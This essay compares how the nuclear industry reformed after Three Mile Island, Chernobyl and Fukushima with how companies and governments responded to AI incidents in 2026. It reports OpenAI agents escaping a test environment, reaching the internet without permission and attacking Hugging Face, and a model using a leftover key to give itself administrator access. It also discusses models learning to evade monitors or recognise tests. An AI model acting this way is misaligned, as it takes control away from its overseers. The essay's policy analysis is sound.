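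Nuclear companies cooperated because an accident at one plant threatened all of them. The public could turn against every reactor at once, and American companies ordered no new ones for about thirty years after Three Mile Island. The common liability fund, an arrangement the commentator Devanney calls a "suicide pact", would also make the owners share the cost of a large accident.

INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the NRC. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) notes that INPO had no legal authority over the companies. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. INPO then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs.

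These companies were barely rivals in 1979, since most had a monopoly on selling electricity in their own area. They lost no customers by lending an engineer to another company. When competition later came to parts of the market, they had long been sharing safety information, and they continued to do so.

AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and they have no shared liability fund and no insurer that checks their safety grades. An accident at OpenAI might lead to stricter rules for all of them, but OpenAI's customers might also move to Anthropic.

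Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition can spread good practice as well. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This is his own account, and it applies best to practices that job candidates can see and care about. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive safety standards down.

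### What Chernobyl changed, and what it didn't

After the Soviet government's silence about Chernobyl, other countries wanted faster warnings. Within five months of the accident, governments agreed on a convention that requires them to tell each other about accidents that could spread radiation across borders. In 1989 operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which arranges for operators to inspect one another's plants, much as INPO does. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires governments to report to one another on their safety work, though it sets no penalties. Soviet engineers also changed the remaining reactors of the Chernobyl type so that they shut down faster and had weaker positive feedback.

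Japan took part in all of this, but its participation did not prevent the accident at Fukushima. In 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment, and the French operator strengthened its flood defences. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences were designed for less than 6. Managers asked for more study and put off building anything. The tsunami three years later was close to the calculated height.

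The industry had international inspections, a relevant accident abroad and its own calculation, but still did not act in time. A sea wall would have cost TEPCO a lot of money immediately, to protect against an event that might not have come for centuries.

### The forecast of an AI Chernobyl

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that led to today's AI, expects a disaster big enough to change minds. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the *Guardian* in November 2026, as quoted in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026). He imagines an AI attack on energy systems that causes a huge power failure and perhaps brings down the financial system. He thinks people could recover and that world leaders other than Trump would take notice.

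This is close to what the 2023 commenter predicted, but Hinton also saw a "significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity. In the interview, reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he said people were putting far too little effort into preventing this. For him, an AI Chernobyl would be useful only if it led to more effort on prevention.

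Others fear that such a disaster would mainly destroy trust. Stephen Casper, who led the work on the Singapore Consensus, said in mid-2026 that almost everyone in AI agrees the field must not have a "Chernobyl moment", according to Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026). Losing trust in a technology does not necessarily make it safer. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors, but this did not improve reactors elsewhere. A frightened public might similarly reject AI in hospitals while armies kept using it.

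### What followed the incidents of 2026

Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". The company had already missed smaller warnings. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using the improvised message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the agents. They decided that the evaluation could continue, and the attack came within weeks.

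One incident made another easier. On 19 July, a model in a separate test found part of a security key that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's own systems and used it to give itself administrator access.

The public response has been much larger, but few of the changes are permanent:

| Response | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | The company stopped some model work and delayed its Astra model |
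| Embedded evaluators | At work inside Anthropic since October |
| Anthropic's training delay | Under way, for at least six weeks |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary |
| US–China hotline for AI incidents | Announced |
| Federal law with risk assessments, audits and waiting periods | Proposed by Amodei |
| Action by American states | Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI, and California has sued it |

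Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials have considered giving it legal force. California's lawsuit could do more. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the suit alleges inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, and if the state wins, every developer will have a stronger financial reason to seal its test environments.

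Anthropic's delay is the biggest sacrifice among the voluntary steps, but it is doubtful that it counts as a response to an accident. The company put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment first. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

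The AI Futures Project estimated how much time the world gains from this. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, its model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable, would do more:

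| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians are very uncertain and assume that the waiting periods stay in force throughout. They also don't account for how the time is used. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to close a serious security hole, the delay will be worth more than two or three days.

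A joint slowdown would gain more time, but it might be illegal. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The National Commission had seen the same obstacle in the oil industry, where executives would have wanted assurance that joint safety work could not lead to antitrust claims.

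Some laws now require AI developers to report incidents, but legislators wrote them before these accidents. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody. The European Union also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. American reactor operators must report much smaller events, including shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical specifications, and the public can read those reports. A rule like that would have covered the near miss at Davis-Besse, and a similar one for AI could have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May.

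### Why a warning may not lead to repair

People may disagree about which danger a disaster revealed. Hinton says the attack he expects could come from an AI acting alone or from one directed by criminals. If criminals were involved, governments might punish them and strengthen the power grid without addressing the AI's own behaviour. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground in 1989, the United States made tankers safer but did little about the risks of deepwater drilling.

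A narrow response can still help. A stronger power grid resists attacks whether or not a human ordered them, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize resilience so much. A stronger grid would help much less against an AI that people had put in charge of it.

A repair can also hide the fault. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. Removing those rewards addresses a cause of the break-ins. If the company instead penalised every break-in that its monitors caught, agents might learn either to stop breaking in or to avoid detection, and the company would record fewer break-ins in both cases. Reactor engineers don't face this problem, since a faulty valve can't learn to evade inspection.

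Developers can keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the result, which reduces the risk that a model merely learns to pass the tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models were much less willing to cause severe harm than Mythos 5. That suggests real progress, unless the newer models were better at recognising a test.

Finally, the first large failure may leave nobody to make repairs. Any earlier failures would come mostly from the systems that were worst at hiding, so fixing the problems those failures reveal might do little about a system that waits longer before acting.

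### Reform time and model time

Even a warning that everyone understands is useful only if reform comes soon enough. Leading AI companies replace their models every few months. If a generation lasts four months, the responses to past accidents would have taken this long:

| Accident | Response | Time taken | AI model generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Convention on early notification | 5 months | 1 |
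| Three Mile Island | Founding of INPO | 9 months | 2 |
| Fukushima | New Japanese regulator | 18 months | 4 to 5 |
| Chernobyl | Founding of WANO | 3 years | 9 |
| Three Mile Island | Executives lose their jobs over Peach Bottom | 9 years | 27 |
| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety takes effect | 10 years | About 30 |

A new safety body took years to gain real influence, even when it was founded within months. The nuclear industry could wait that long because its reactors hardly changed. American utilities ordered no new ones, so inspectors spent decades improving the same hundred or so.

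An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a warning reveals a fault that has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the first year. In one case the yearly risk stays the same until people fix the fault, and in the other it doubles every year as AI becomes more capable:

| Years until the repair | Total risk if the yearly risk is constant | Total risk if it doubles every year |
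|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |

Slow reform is tolerable when the danger grows slowly, but not when it grows quickly. Reactors are much closer to the first case, since an old reactor doesn't become twice as dangerous each year.

AI does have one advantage, since developers can change software much faster than engineers can rebuild a reactor. A company can update every copy it runs within days, though not the open-weight copies that other people have downloaded. But Lifland expects the deeper problem of aligning a superintelligence to need many years of safety research, and doubts that the companies' plans to speed up this research with AI will shorten it to a year or two.

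Organisations can also improve safety quickly when one authority is in charge. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set up a new safety programme in 54 days, and it has never lost a submarine certified under it. No one has that kind of authority over rival AI companies, let alone rival countries.

Governments could save time by deciding in advance what an accident will trigger. For example, a law could require a developer to stop using a model internally as soon as the model breaks out of a test, and to keep it off until outside investigators have found the cause. American reactor licences already work this way. When emergency cooling equipment fails, the 72-hour limit for repairing it starts immediately, and nobody first has to show that the failure was serious.
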